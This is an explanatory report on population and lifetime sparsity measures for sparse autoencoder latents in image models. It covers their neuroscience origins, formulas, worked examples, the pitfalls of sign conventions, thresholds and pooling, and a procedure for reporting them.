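# Population and lifetime sparsity as diagnostics of sparse autoencoder features in image models

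## Sparse autoencoders on image models, and where the two measures come from

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one. It turns each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the original vector from that list as closely as it can. Researchers hope that each entry in the list stands for one property of the input that a person can name, such as "landing gear" or "blue feathers", which is rarely true of the entries in the original vector.

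Two measures describe how sparse such a list is. Population sparsity measures how few entries are active for one image or piece of an image. Lifetime sparsity measures how few images activate one entry. Both need little compute and no labels, which makes them attractive as diagnostics. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) observe in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that researchers very often judge SAEs on image models only by reconstruction error and structural properties such as sparsity, without asking people whether the entries make sense.

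### How a picture becomes activation vectors

Most SAE work on images uses the vision transformer, which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced. The model cuts a picture of H by W pixels into squares of P by P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with P = 16 yields 196 patches. A learned matrix maps the pixel values of each patch to a vector of 768 numbers in the Base version of the model and 1,024 in the Large one. The model adds to this vector a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. It also places one extra vector, the class token, before the patch vectors, and this token doesn't correspond to any part of the picture.

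Every layer then updates all 197 vectors. In the attention step, the vectors exchange information across the whole image, so a patch vector in a late layer also carries information from outside its own 16-pixel square. The final class token vector serves as a summary of the image. Below, a neuron means one coordinate of such a vector.

Convolutional networks, the older family of image models, instead produce feature maps, which are stacks of grids with one grid for each learned filter. The values at one grid position across the whole stack form a vector with one coordinate per filter. Dosovitskiy and colleagues use such vectors in a hybrid variant of their model, where they flatten a feature map into a sequence of vectors and feed it to a transformer. An SAE can take vectors from either kind of model.

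One picture can therefore supply a single vector or a couple of hundred, and research groups choose differently. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, train on randomly drawn patch vectors. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, use one SAE for patches and another for class tokens, because the class token gathers information from many patches and lies closer to the model's predictions. The orientation-selectivity study *IRIS* (2026) trains on both kinds together, using all the tokens from 256 images. Chiaburu and colleagues also need vectors for whole images, and they average the patch vectors when a model has no class token. Each vector that goes into the SAE is one sample, so a sparsity figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether the samples were patches, class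 tokens or images.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A concept is a property of images that a person can name, and neurons often don't match concepts one to one. Stevens and colleagues note that attempts to label neurons one by one run into concepts that are spread over several neurons and single neurons that encode several concepts. A neuron that encodes several concepts is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic.

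The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) illustrate how these concept vectors add. They generated a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture with both, and passed all three through a vision transformer. The sum of the activation vectors for the first two pictures was close to the vector for the combined picture. Photographs of a dog, a cat and the two together gave a similar result. Over ten further examples, the effect was statistically significant in the model's activations (p < 10⁻⁵) but not in the raw pixels (p ≈ 0.88).

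Ten examples is a small sample, and additivity alone does not show that concepts outnumber neurons. Klindt and colleagues consider this likely because the world contains far more kinds of things than a model has coordinates.

A toy case shows how superposition makes neurons polysemantic. Suppose two neurons represent three concepts, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which lie 120 degrees apart. The first neuron changes with all three concepts and the second with two of them, so neither represents a single concept. A concept is easy to identify when it is the only one in a picture, because the activation vector lies along its direction. If all three are present in equal strength, their vectors cancel to zero and the concepts can't be recovered.

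Packing of this kind works only when few concepts are present at once. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, gives conditions under which one can recover the original sparse quantities from fewer measurements. This is the theoretical reason to look for a sparse list. Chiaburu and colleagues hold that sparsity does not guarantee one concept per entry.

### The autoencoder

Let **x** be an activation vector with *d* neurons and **z** the sparse list, with *m* entries, where *m* is usually much larger than *d*. In the standard form, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline for language models and Stevens and colleagues use for image models, the encoder, decoder and training loss are

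$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbf{z} &= \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big)\\
\hat{\mathbf{x}} &= W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}\\
\mathcal{L} &= \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert \mathbf{z}\rVert_1
\end{aligned}
$$

The encoder subtracts a learned offset, compares the result with one learned direction for each entry of **z**, adds a bias, and sets negative values to zero (the ReLU function). Each column of the decoder matrix is a direction in the image model's activation space. The reconstruction is the sum of the decoder columns whose entries are active, each weighted by its activation, plus the offset. None of this changes the image model. Stevens and colleagues expand 768 neurons in CLIP, an image model trained with captions, to 24,576 entries, a 32-fold expansion.

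This report follows Gao and colleagues in calling the entries of **z** latents. Many papers say "feature", and Chiaburu and colleagues use "features", "concepts", "neurons" and "codes" interchangeably. It is useful to distinguish latents from concepts because the match between them is in dispute. A latent is active when its activation exceeds a stated threshold, usually zero, and the number of active latents for one sample is that sample's L0.

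The last term of the loss makes **z** sparse. It adds up the sizes of all activations (the L1 norm) and multiplies the sum by a constant λ, so training removes small activations that do little for the reconstruction. L1 stands in for L0, the number of nonzero activations, because a count has no useful gradient. But since every positive activation adds to the L1 term, training shrinks all of them toward zero, including those the reconstruction needs. L0 also can't be set in advance, so it has to be found by training with several values of λ and measuring the result. This is why Stevens and colleagues train with L1 and then select among models by L0.

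A TopK SAE drops the penalty. It replaces the encoder by

$$
\mathbf{z}=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}})\big)
$$

which keeps the *k* largest latents for each sample and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then reconstruction error alone. Gao and colleagues report that the *k* largest values are almost always positive for reasonable choices of *k*, so L0 equals *k* in practice. *SPG* (2026), an application to finding defects in images, lists ReLU with L1 and TopK as the common choices and adopts TopK.

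Giving every sample the same number of active latents is a strong assumption for images, where one patch may show plain sky and the next a crowded street. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) relaxes this assumption by keeping the *n* × *k* largest activations across a batch of *n* samples, so some samples get more than *k* active latents and others fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch-wide selection.

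### Rows and columns

Now encode many samples and stack the results in a table, with one row per sample and one column per latent. Chiaburu and colleagues set up such a matrix for patches and warn that some metrics need its rows and others its columns. Here is a very small one, with invented numbers:

| Patch | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Active latents in the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
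| Wheel | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Wing | 1.7 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 2 |
| Tyre | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Tail | 2.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 2 |
| **Active patches in the column** | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | |

Each row shows population sparsity, with two of the four latents active on every patch. Each column shows lifetime sparsity, which varies widely between latents. Latent 1 is active on every patch, so only small differences in its strength can distinguish a wheel from a tail. Latents 2 and 3 are each active on half the patches. Latent 4 is dead, meaning it is never active on the samples examined. A TopK SAE with *k* = 2 would produce rows like these, and the TopK rule does not prevent columns like these.

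Whether a sample is a patch or a whole image affects both the rows and the columns of the table. To get a row for an image, Chiaburu and colleagues take each latent's largest activation over all patches of that image. Suppose a TopK SAE allows 32 active latents per patch and the image has 196 patches. The image's row then contains at least 32 active latents, if every patch uses the same ones, and at most 6,272, if no two patches share any. In the columns, a latent active on exactly one patch of every image has a firing rate (the fraction of samples on which it is active) of about 0.5% over patches and 100% over images.

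### Single cells and whole populations

The two measures are older than SAEs and come from visual neuroscience, where they were applied to biological neurons. SAEs are connected to that work through dictionary learning, which looks for a set of directions whose sparse sums reconstruct the data. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a paper on SAEs for a language model, traces the method to Olshausen and Field and adds that in its original setting the biological neurons were themselves the sparse factors of natural images. In an SAE, the latents are the sparse factors, and the model's neurons supply the dense data to be explained. When a result from the cortex is applied to an SAE, the cortical neurons therefore correspond to the latents.

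For decades the standard technique recorded one cell at a time. An experimenter could show that cell many pictures and measure how selective it was, which is lifetime sparsity, but could not see how many other cells responded to each picture. Researchers inferred population sparsity from single cells, which is risky. If 100 cells each respond to 1% of the images, each image might activate exactly one cell, or all 100 cells might respond to the same 1% of images. Recordings from single cells would look the same in both cases. The modelling paper *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* describes lifetime sparseness as relatively easy to measure in real neurons but a poor measure of how populations encode images, and notes that the two correlate surprisingly badly for some coding schemes.

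Large-scale imaging made the direct measurement possible, first in rodents. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) then reported it in awake macaques. The researchers showed 2,250 natural images to two monkeys while recording 1,225 cells in the primary visual cortex of one and 982 in the other, using a fluorescent calcium indicator. They counted a response as strong if it exceeded half of that cell's peak. An average image strongly activated 0.49% of the cells in one monkey and 0.42% in the other. The average cell responded strongly to 0.49% and 0.41% of the images.

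The two pairs of figures are nearly equal, which Tang and colleagues present as evidence that lifetime and population sparseness go together. But the averages could hardly have differed, because both percentages count the same events, in which a cell's response to an image exceeds half its peak, and divide by the same number of cell-image pairs. The only difference is the order in which the events are added up. Recording the cells together is useful mainly because it shows how much the number of strongly active cells varies from one image to the next.

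The threshold for counting a response also matters, because weaker responses carry information that a half-peak count leaves out. For the first monkey, a decoder that used only the strongest 0.5% of responses identified the right image out of 2,250 in 28% of cases, compared with 54% when it used all responses. It needed the top 40% to come near its full performance. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* argues that responses in visual cortex are distributed rather than strongly sparse, with moderate lifetime sparseness that varies widely between neighbouring cells. Researchers still disagree about how sparse the cortex is, probably partly because they differ in what they count as a response.

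### From measurement to training target

Around 2014, researchers training networks to learn useful image features without labels began to impose the two kinds of sparsity directly. In *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2014) imposed lifetime sparsity, constraining the columns. For each hidden unit, they kept the largest few percent of its activations across a mini-batch (the samples processed in one training step) and set the others to zero. Every unit therefore stays active for some samples in each mini-batch and keeps learning, which guards against dead units. For convolutional networks, they added a spatial rule that keeps only the largest activation in each feature map for each image. With a mini-batch of 100 images, each filter then has 100 "winners", and the lifetime rule keeps the top few percent of those.

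Increasing sparsity did not always improve the features. On handwritten digits, mild constraints produced tiny local strokes of little use for classification, moderate ones produced longer strokes that were more useful, and severe ones produced patterns too global to split a digit into parts. Makhzani and Frey switched the constraint off after training, so the final representation was less sparse than the training target.

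*No more meta-parameter tuning in unsupervised sparse feature learning* (Romero, Radeva and Gatta, 2014) imposed the most extreme forms of population and lifetime sparsity together. "Strong" population sparsity requires exactly one active output for each sample. "Strong" lifetime sparsity requires every output to be either fully on or fully off, and to be on for the same number of samples as every other output. With 1,000 samples and 100 outputs, the two conditions together require each output to be active exactly ten times. Either condition alone permits a useless solution, because strong population sparsity would allow a single output to be active for all 1,000 samples, and strong lifetime sparsity would allow all outputs to be active on the same samples.

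Their algorithm goes through the samples one by one and picks the output with the highest activation after subtracting a penalty that grows each time that output is picked. The network then trains to match the resulting table of ones and zeros. On STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a classifier built on 1,600 such outputs reached 56.6% accuracy, against 53.5% for sparse filtering, an earlier method that also needed little tuning. Because the method always applies both constraints, the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain. The target also suits sorting better than decomposition, because it allows only one active output per sample. A patch showing an elephant and a pink ball therefore needs an output of its own, whereas under superposition it would be the sum of two.

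Current SAEs use some of these ideas. Gao and colleagues take TopK from Makhzani and Frey's k-sparse autoencoder, which fixes the number of active units in each row. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proposes a Feature Choice variant that constrains the columns instead, so that every latent activates in every batch and none is dead. BatchTopK fixes only the total number of active units in a batch, so the counts per row and per column can both vary.

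## How the two measures are defined and computed

Population and lifetime sparsity both summarise the same table of activations, which has a row for each sample and a column for each latent. The simplest summary counts the active entries in a row or column. A graded summary also accounts for their strengths, so one strong and one weak activation count as sparser than two equal ones. Papers call both kinds of summary "sparsity", but a latent can be sparse by one and not by the other.

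### Counting measures

Let the table have *N* samples and *m* latents, let *z*ᵢⱼ be the activation of latent *j* on sample *i*, and let θ be the threshold above which a latent counts as active. Set *a*ᵢⱼ to 1 if *z*ᵢⱼ > θ and to 0 otherwise. The three counting measures are then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{L0}_i &= \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_{ij} && \text{(active latents on sample } i)\\
p_i &= \frac{\mathrm{L0}_i}{m} && \text{(active fraction on sample } i)\\
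f_j &= \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{ij} && \text{(firing rate of latent } j)
\end{aligned}
$$

L0 and the active fraction are computed over a row, so they measure population sparsity, while the firing rate is computed over a column and measures lifetime sparsity. For all three, a lower value means sparser activity.

Here is a table with four images, each encoded as a single vector, and five latents. The threshold is zero.

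| Image | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 | L0 | Active fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.4 |
| **Firing rate** | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | | |

All four images have the same L0, while the firing rates cover the whole range from 0 to 1.

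### Why the two averages always agree

The mean active fraction in this table is 0.4. The mean firing rate is (1 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 0)/5, which is also 0.4. This holds for every table, because a double sum doesn't depend on the order of summation:

$$
\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i
=\frac{1}{Nm}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_{ij}
=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{ij}\right)
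=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j
$$

The proof requires both averages to use the same samples, the same threshold and all *m* latents, including dead ones. Comparing the mean firing rate with the mean L0 divided by *m* is a simple and useful check. If they differ, either one of these conditions has failed or the code has a bug.

The mean firing rate therefore adds no information beyond the mean L0, but the spread of the firing rates around their mean can. In a larger set of images, five latents would have a mean firing rate of 0.4 if each were active on 40% of the images, or if two were active on every image and three were dead.

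Firing rates can vary very widely across latents. In *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, Kola Ayonrinde ranked the latents of some publicly released language-model SAEs by firing rate and found that the rates fitted a Zipf curve well (R² = 0.982), with the rate at rank *i* proportional to 1/(*i* + β)^α. For activations from GPT-2, a small language model, Ayonrinde estimated α at about 1.0 and β at about 6.8.

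For an SAE with 6,144 latents and a mean active fraction of 0.8%, the level Ayonrinde used in training, the curve gives a firing rate of about 94% for the most frequent latent and about 0.24% for the median latent. About 85% of the latents fire less often than the mean. The fit comes from text, and Ayonrinde does not establish how firing rates would be distributed for images.

### Graded measures

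Graded measures work on any list of non-negative numbers *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ. For population sparsity, the list is a row and *n* is the number of latents. For lifetime sparsity, it is a column and *n* is the number of samples. The Treves–Rolls index is the squared mean divided by the mean square, which simplifies to

$$
a=\frac{(r_1+\dots+r_n)^2}{n\,(r_1^2+\dots+r_n^2)}
$$

If *k* of the *n* values are equal and the rest are zero, the index is exactly *k*/*n*, which is the active fraction for a row or the firing rate for a column. If the active values are unequal, the index is lower, so it never exceeds the fraction of active entries. The index also equals 1/(1 + *c*²), where *c* is the standard deviation of the list divided by its mean.

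The Vinje–Gallant form turns the index round and stretches it. The smallest possible value of *a* is 1/*n*, which occurs when a single entry is active, so

$$
S=\frac{1-a}{1-\frac{1}{n}}
$$

runs from 0 for a perfectly even list to 1 for a list with one active entry. Reilly, Goodwin and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis*, use this formula in both directions for cells in the auditory cortex of mice. Their *r* is a cell's "firing rate", which in neuroscience means spikes per second. It therefore corresponds to a latent's activation and not to a latent's firing rate.

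The name or citation given for a formula does not reliably show which version was computed. In *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders*, Johnson, Krouglova and colleagues (2025) use the rescaled form but name it after Treves and Rolls. In *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, Willmore, Bulstrode and Tolhurst cite Vinje and Gallant but compute 1 − *a* without the rescaling, so their values cannot exceed 1 − 1/*n*. This makes no practical difference for their 1,000 image patches, where the maximum is 0.999, but for four images the maximum would be 0.75.

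Hoyer's measure compares the sum of the absolute values with the square root of the sum of squares:

$$
H=\frac{\sqrt{n}-\dfrac{\sum_i |r_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}}}{\sqrt{n}-1}
$$

Falez, Tirilly and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Visual Feature Learning with Spike-timing-dependent Plasticity*, use it to compare an autoencoder for small image patches with a spiking neural network. For non-negative lists it contains the same information as the Treves–Rolls index. Substituting *a* into the formula gives

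$$
H=\frac{1-\sqrt{a}}{1-\sqrt{1/n}}
$$

which is the Vinje–Gallant form with two square roots added. The two measures always put lists of equal length in the same order, though their values differ between the extremes.

For image 1, the activations sum to 5 and their squares to 17. The Treves–Rolls index is 25/(5 × 17) = 0.29, and the Vinje–Gallant value is (1 − 0.29)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.88. The full results are:

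| List | Treves–Rolls | Vinje–Gallant | Hoyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 1 and 4: (4, 0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Image 2: (4, 2, 0, 0, 0) | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Image 3: (4, 0, 3, 0, 0) | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Latent 1: (4, 4, 4, 4) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent 2: (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Latent 3: (0, 0, 3, 0) | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Latent 4: (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Latent 5: (0, 0, 0, 0) | undefined | undefined | undefined |

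Image 3 is less sparse than image 1, although both have two active latents, because its activations (4 and 3) are closer together than image 1's (4 and 1). Sparsity is undefined for the dead latent because the formulas divide zero by zero.

Counts and graded measures can also give opposite results. A latent with activations (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 4) responds strongly to one image and faintly to the rest. Its firing rate is 1, the densest possible, but its Vinje–Gallant value is 0.95, close to the sparsest. Latent 1 has the same firing rate but a Vinje–Gallant value of 0, because it doesn't distinguish between the images. The best reason to compute a graded lifetime measure as well is that firing rate alone can't tell these two latents apart.

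The population version of the Vinje–Gallant measure is hard to use in large SAEs because its values are all close to 1. A sample with L0 active latents out of *m* scores at least (*m* − L0)/(*m* − 1), so with 24,576 latents and an L0 of 20, every sample scores between 0.9992 and 1. Multiplying the Treves–Rolls index by *m* avoids this problem. This gives the squared sum of the activations divided by the sum of their squares, which can be read as an effective number of active latents. For images 1, 2 and 3, this number is 1.47, 1.80 and 1.96.

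### The graded averages need not agree

The mean Vinje–Gallant value is 0.83 over the four images (population sparsity) and 0.67 over the four latents that have a value (lifetime sparsity). Counting the dead latent as perfectly sparse raises the lifetime mean to 0.73, and counting it as perfectly dense lowers it to 0.53, so the lifetime mean stays below the population mean however the dead latent is counted.

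A small change to the table shows that no general identity links the two averages for graded measures. Replacing every 4 in the first column with a 1 leaves the lifetime values unchanged, because graded measures ignore the overall scale of a list. The population values change because latent 1 is now weaker relative to the other latents in each row. The four images score 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.75, and their mean falls from 0.83 to 0.79. Under the counting measures, one average cannot change without the other.

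Reilly and colleagues computed both measures from recordings of 46 cells, made while playing 519 mouse calls and a synthetic reconstruction of each. Median lifetime sparseness was 0.43 for the natural calls and slightly but significantly lower, at 0.40, for the synthetic ones (p = 3.7 × 10⁻⁶). Median population sparseness did not change significantly (0.63 for natural calls and 0.62 for synthetic, p = 0.27).

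The dependence on scale matters for SAEs because the scale of a latent can be arbitrary. Multiplying a latent's activations by four and dividing its decoder column by four leaves the reconstruction unchanged but changes the graded population values. Ayonrinde fixes every decoder column at length 1, so a latent's activation equals the size of its contribution to the reconstruction. For an SAE without that constraint, one should multiply each activation by the length of its decoder column before computing a graded population measure. This rescaling doesn't affect lifetime values or counts at a threshold of zero.

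### Opposite sign conventions

Some measures rise as activity becomes sparser and others fall, and papers call both kinds "sparseness". For a list of *n* values, the extremes are:

| Measure | One entry active | All entries equal |
|---|---|---|
| Active fraction, firing rate | 1/*n* | 1 |
| Treves–Rolls | 1/*n* | 1 |
| 1 − Treves–Rolls | 1 − 1/*n* | 0 |
| Vinje–Gallant | 1 | 0 |
| Hoyer | 1 | 0 |

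The choice of scale can reverse the apparent meaning of a finding. In *Population imaging at subcellular resolution supports specific and local inhibition*, Wienisch and Murthy (2016) imaged granule cells, a type of inhibitory cell, in the olfactory bulb of mice while presenting 20 odour stimuli. They define lifetime sparseness so that a cell responding evenly to all odours scores close to 1 and a selective cell scores close to 0. They report that population sparseness correlated at 0.78 with the amount of input the odour produced. The fraction of active cells also rose with the input, with a correlation of 0.81, so stronger input made the activity denser. A reader used to the Vinje–Gallant scale would conclude from the first correlation that stronger input made the activity sparser.

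Johnson and colleagues run into the same difficulty within a single appendix. They trained autoencoders with 2 to 2,048 latents on handwritten digits and measured sparsity both as the percentage of units whose response exceeds a threshold and with the rescaled Treves–Rolls index. They report that sparsity increases with the number of latents on both measures. As printed, however, the percentage rises when more units are active and the index rises when activity is more concentrated, so the results contradict each other if both curves rise. Presumably they plotted the percentage of inactive units, or "increases" refers to sparsity and not to the plotted number. Stating the value of each measure for a single active entry would have made this clear.

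### Choices that change the numbers

ReLU and TopK SAEs produce exact zeros, so zero is a natural threshold for counting a unit as active. Falez and colleagues instead use a sigmoid, whose output is always above zero, so a threshold of zero would count every unit as active on every patch. With a sigmoid, only a graded measure or a higher threshold is informative.

Raising the threshold in the worked table from 0 to 1 removes the weak activations of latent 4. The L0 values become 1, 2, 2 and 1, the mean active fraction falls to 0.3, and latent 4 is now dead, as latent 5 already was. The mean firing rate is also 0.3, since the two means are equal at any threshold as long as both measures use the same one.

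A threshold can instead be set relative to each latent's peak. Under a half-peak rule, latent 4 remains active on two images because its peak is only 1. The chosen level can change the result of a comparison. When Reilly and colleagues counted calls that drove a cell above half its maximum response, the median cell had 17 such natural calls and 10 synthetic ones (p = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴). At a quarter of the maximum, the medians were 79 and 81, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.64). A peak-relative threshold also depends on the largest response in the data, which tends to grow with more samples.

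The sample used to compute a firing rate may be a patch, a class token or an image, and it may change even within one project. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) trains SAEs on CLIP with one class token per image for most of its experiments. For its experiments on steering a model's answers, it trains on two randomly chosen token vectors per image and then applies the SAE to all of an image's tokens. Firing rates are shares of images in the first setting and shares of tokens in the second, so they are not comparable even though the image model and dataset are the same.

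Describing a whole image with an SAE that works on patches requires pooling the patches' rows into one. Suppose the four rows of the worked table were four patches of one image. Taking each latent's maximum gives (4, 2, 3, 1, 0), and taking the sum, as Falez and colleagues do within each quarter of an image, gives (16, 2, 3, 2, 0). Both pooled rows have an L0 of 4, double that of any single patch. For non-negative latents and a threshold of zero, the maximum, sum and mean always give the same L0, because a latent is active after pooling if it was active on at least one patch.

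The graded values do depend on the pooling method. The Vinje–Gallant value of the pooled row is 0.42 for the maximum and 0.77 for the sum, while the separate patches average 0.83. Latent 1 is active on every patch, so its sum dominates the pooled row and makes the row look sparse. The mean gives the same graded value as the sum, but not the same count once the threshold is above zero, because averaging lowers the value of a latent that is active on only one patch.

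The Treves–Rolls and Vinje–Gallant formulas assume non-negative activations. For the row (4, −4, 0, 0, 0), the positive and negative values cancel in the mean, so the Treves–Rolls index is 0 and the Vinje–Gallant value is 1.25, above its intended maximum of 1. Taking absolute values first gives 0.40 and 0.75. Hoyer's formula already uses absolute values.

ReLU latents are never negative. A TopK encoder without a ReLU can output a negative value when fewer than *k* latents are positive, but this is rare. Negative values are mainly a problem when comparing an SAE with the image model's own neurons, which usually take both signs. Shifting the values to make them positive is not a substitute for taking absolute values. For example, adding 1 to every activation of latent 4 turns (1, 0, 0, 1) into (2, 1, 1, 2) and lowers its Vinje–Gallant value from 0.67 to 0.13.

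Leaving the dead latent out of the worked table raises the mean firing rate and the mean active fraction from 0.4 to 0.5. It lowers the mean population sparsity on the Vinje–Gallant scale from 0.83 to 0.77, because each row now has four entries instead of five. An SAE with many dead latents can therefore have a very low active fraction simply because it is too wide for its data. Removing dead latents doesn't change L0, which is one reason to prefer L0 for comparing SAEs of different widths.

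Neuroscientists face a similar choice when they decide which cells to include. Reilly and colleagues kept only cells that responded to the calls, so they warn that their population values don't describe the full population, and they use them only to compare the two sets of calls. In an SAE, the silent latents are all recorded, so population sparsity is easy to compute with or without them. The number of latents counted as dead depends on how many inputs one checks. Ayonrinde cites a rule for language models that counts a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activity. Few image studies could reach that number with class tokens, because each image has only one.

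### What each type of autoencoder fixes in advance

A measured value is informative only if the training method left it free to vary. Ayonrinde describes an SAE as allocating a limited number of active entries in each batch among the cells of the table. Training methods limit these entries by row, by column or only in total, and this determines which values can vary.

| Type | Rows (population) | Columns (lifetime) | After training |
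|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Free, under pressure from λ | Free | Same rule |
| TopK | L0 = *k* on every sample | Only the mean, *k*/*m* | Same rule |
| BatchTopK, Mutual Choice | Only the mean L0 in a batch | Only the mean firing rate in a batch | With a threshold, nothing exact |
| Feature Choice | Only the mean L0 in a batch | Every latent's firing rate in a batch | With a threshold, nothing exact |

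In a TopK SAE, the choice of *k* fixes the L0, provided that the *k* selected values are positive. It also fixes the mean firing rate, which equals the mean L0 divided by the number of latents. With *k* = 32 and 24,576 latents, the mean firing rate is 0.13%, even if the weights are random. The firing rates of individual latents can still vary, and they are the only counting measure of a TopK SAE that can provide information about training.

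Feature Choice SAEs instead give each latent a quota of tokens in every batch, and the latent is active on the tokens where its encoder value is highest. In the uniform version, all quotas are equal. Ayonrinde prefers quotas that follow the Zipf curve described above, which recover over 10% more of the language model's performance than equal quotas do. Because the quotas fix how often each latent fires, a histogram of firing rates on training batches reproduces the designer's choice, and there are no dead latents. The L0 of individual samples can still vary.

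Firing rates don't show whether a quota has forced a latent to activate on unsuitable tokens. Ayonrinde used batches of 1,536 tokens, so an active fraction of 0.8% gives each latent about 12 tokens per batch on average. A latent for something rare must fill its quota even in a batch where that thing doesn't occur, and its weakest activations may then have little to do with its usual meaning. Ayonrinde recommends large batches for this method, so that suitable tokens for each latent are likely to appear every few batches.

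A Mutual Choice SAE limits only the total number of active latents in a batch, so L0 can vary between inputs. Ayonrinde describes BatchTopK as closely analogous. In Ayonrinde's language-model SAE, the distribution of active latents per token had two peaks. The lower peak came from the marker that opens every text, which always has the same activation vector and activated only about ten latents. The mean L0 alone would not show these two groups.

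Selection across a batch makes a sample's L0 depend on the other samples, which is a problem when encoding a single image. BatchTopK therefore switches to a fixed threshold after training, and Ayonrinde suggests doing the same when encoding single tokens with the Choice methods. With a fixed threshold, the mean L0 is no longer constrained to equal *k*.

The worked table shows how the measured L0 can drift from the setting. A budget of six active entries for the four images, an average of 1.5 per image, keeps the four 4s, the 3 and the 2, so the images have 1, 2, 2 and 1 active latents. An activation threshold of 1.5 would make the same selection. If the same threshold is applied to new images, the mean L0 is 2 when they all resemble image 3 and 1 when they all resemble image 1. The setting predicts the measured L0 only when the new data resemble the data used to set the threshold. Pach and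 colleagues call their BatchTopK setting of 20 the maximum number of non-zero latents, but the batch-wide rule limits only the average, so a single image can have more than 20. Anyone who uses such an SAE should report the measured L0 alongside the setting.

In autoencoders with an L1 penalty, λ strongly influences both measures but fixes neither, so both still provide information. An older kind of penalty acts on the columns. Falez and colleagues use one to pull each hidden unit's average activation over a batch towards a target, 0.005 in most of their settings. This controls the average strength of a unit's responses but not how often it responds. A unit could reach the target by responding fully to 0.5% of patches or by responding at a strength of 0.005 to all of them. If its activations never reach exactly zero, its firing rate at a threshold of zero would be 1 in both cases. A graded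 lifetime measure or a higher threshold would distinguish the two.

### A procedure for computing and reporting both measures

The full table rarely fits in memory. For a million patches and 24,576 latents, it would take up about 98 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. But all the measures above can be computed from only three running totals for each latent and three for each sample.

1. Decide what a sample is (patch, class token or pooled image), which images to use, and how to pool if pooling is necessary. Use images that the SAE did not see in training.
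2. Run the SAE with its test-time rule. For BatchTopK, this means the fixed threshold and not the batch-wide selection.
3. Choose the activity threshold, normally zero for ReLU and TopK latents. If activations can be negative, take absolute values and say so. If the decoder columns differ in length, multiply each activation by the length of its column before computing graded population values.
4. For each sample, compute the number of active latents, the sum of the activations and the sum of their squares. These give the L0, the active fraction and the Treves–Rolls index of the row. Store them and discard the row.
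5. For each latent, add to the same three totals over all samples. If they are *C*, *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ at the end, the firing rate is *C*/*N* and the Treves–Rolls index of the column is *Q*₁²/(*N* × *Q*₂).
6. Check that the mean L0 divided by *m* equals the mean firing rate over all *m* latents. If it doesn't, look for a mismatch in samples, threshold or denominator before going further.
7. Report the mean L0 and its spread over samples, together with the setting of *k* or λ. Give *m*, so that readers can work out the active fraction.
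8. Report the distribution of firing rates: the median, a histogram on a logarithmic scale, and the shares of dead and dense latents with the cut-offs used. State *N* as well, because a latent that is silent on 1,000 samples may be active on the next 1,000.
9. If you report a graded measure, print its formula and the value it assigns to a list with one active entry. Average lifetime values over the latents that are not dead, and say how many those are.

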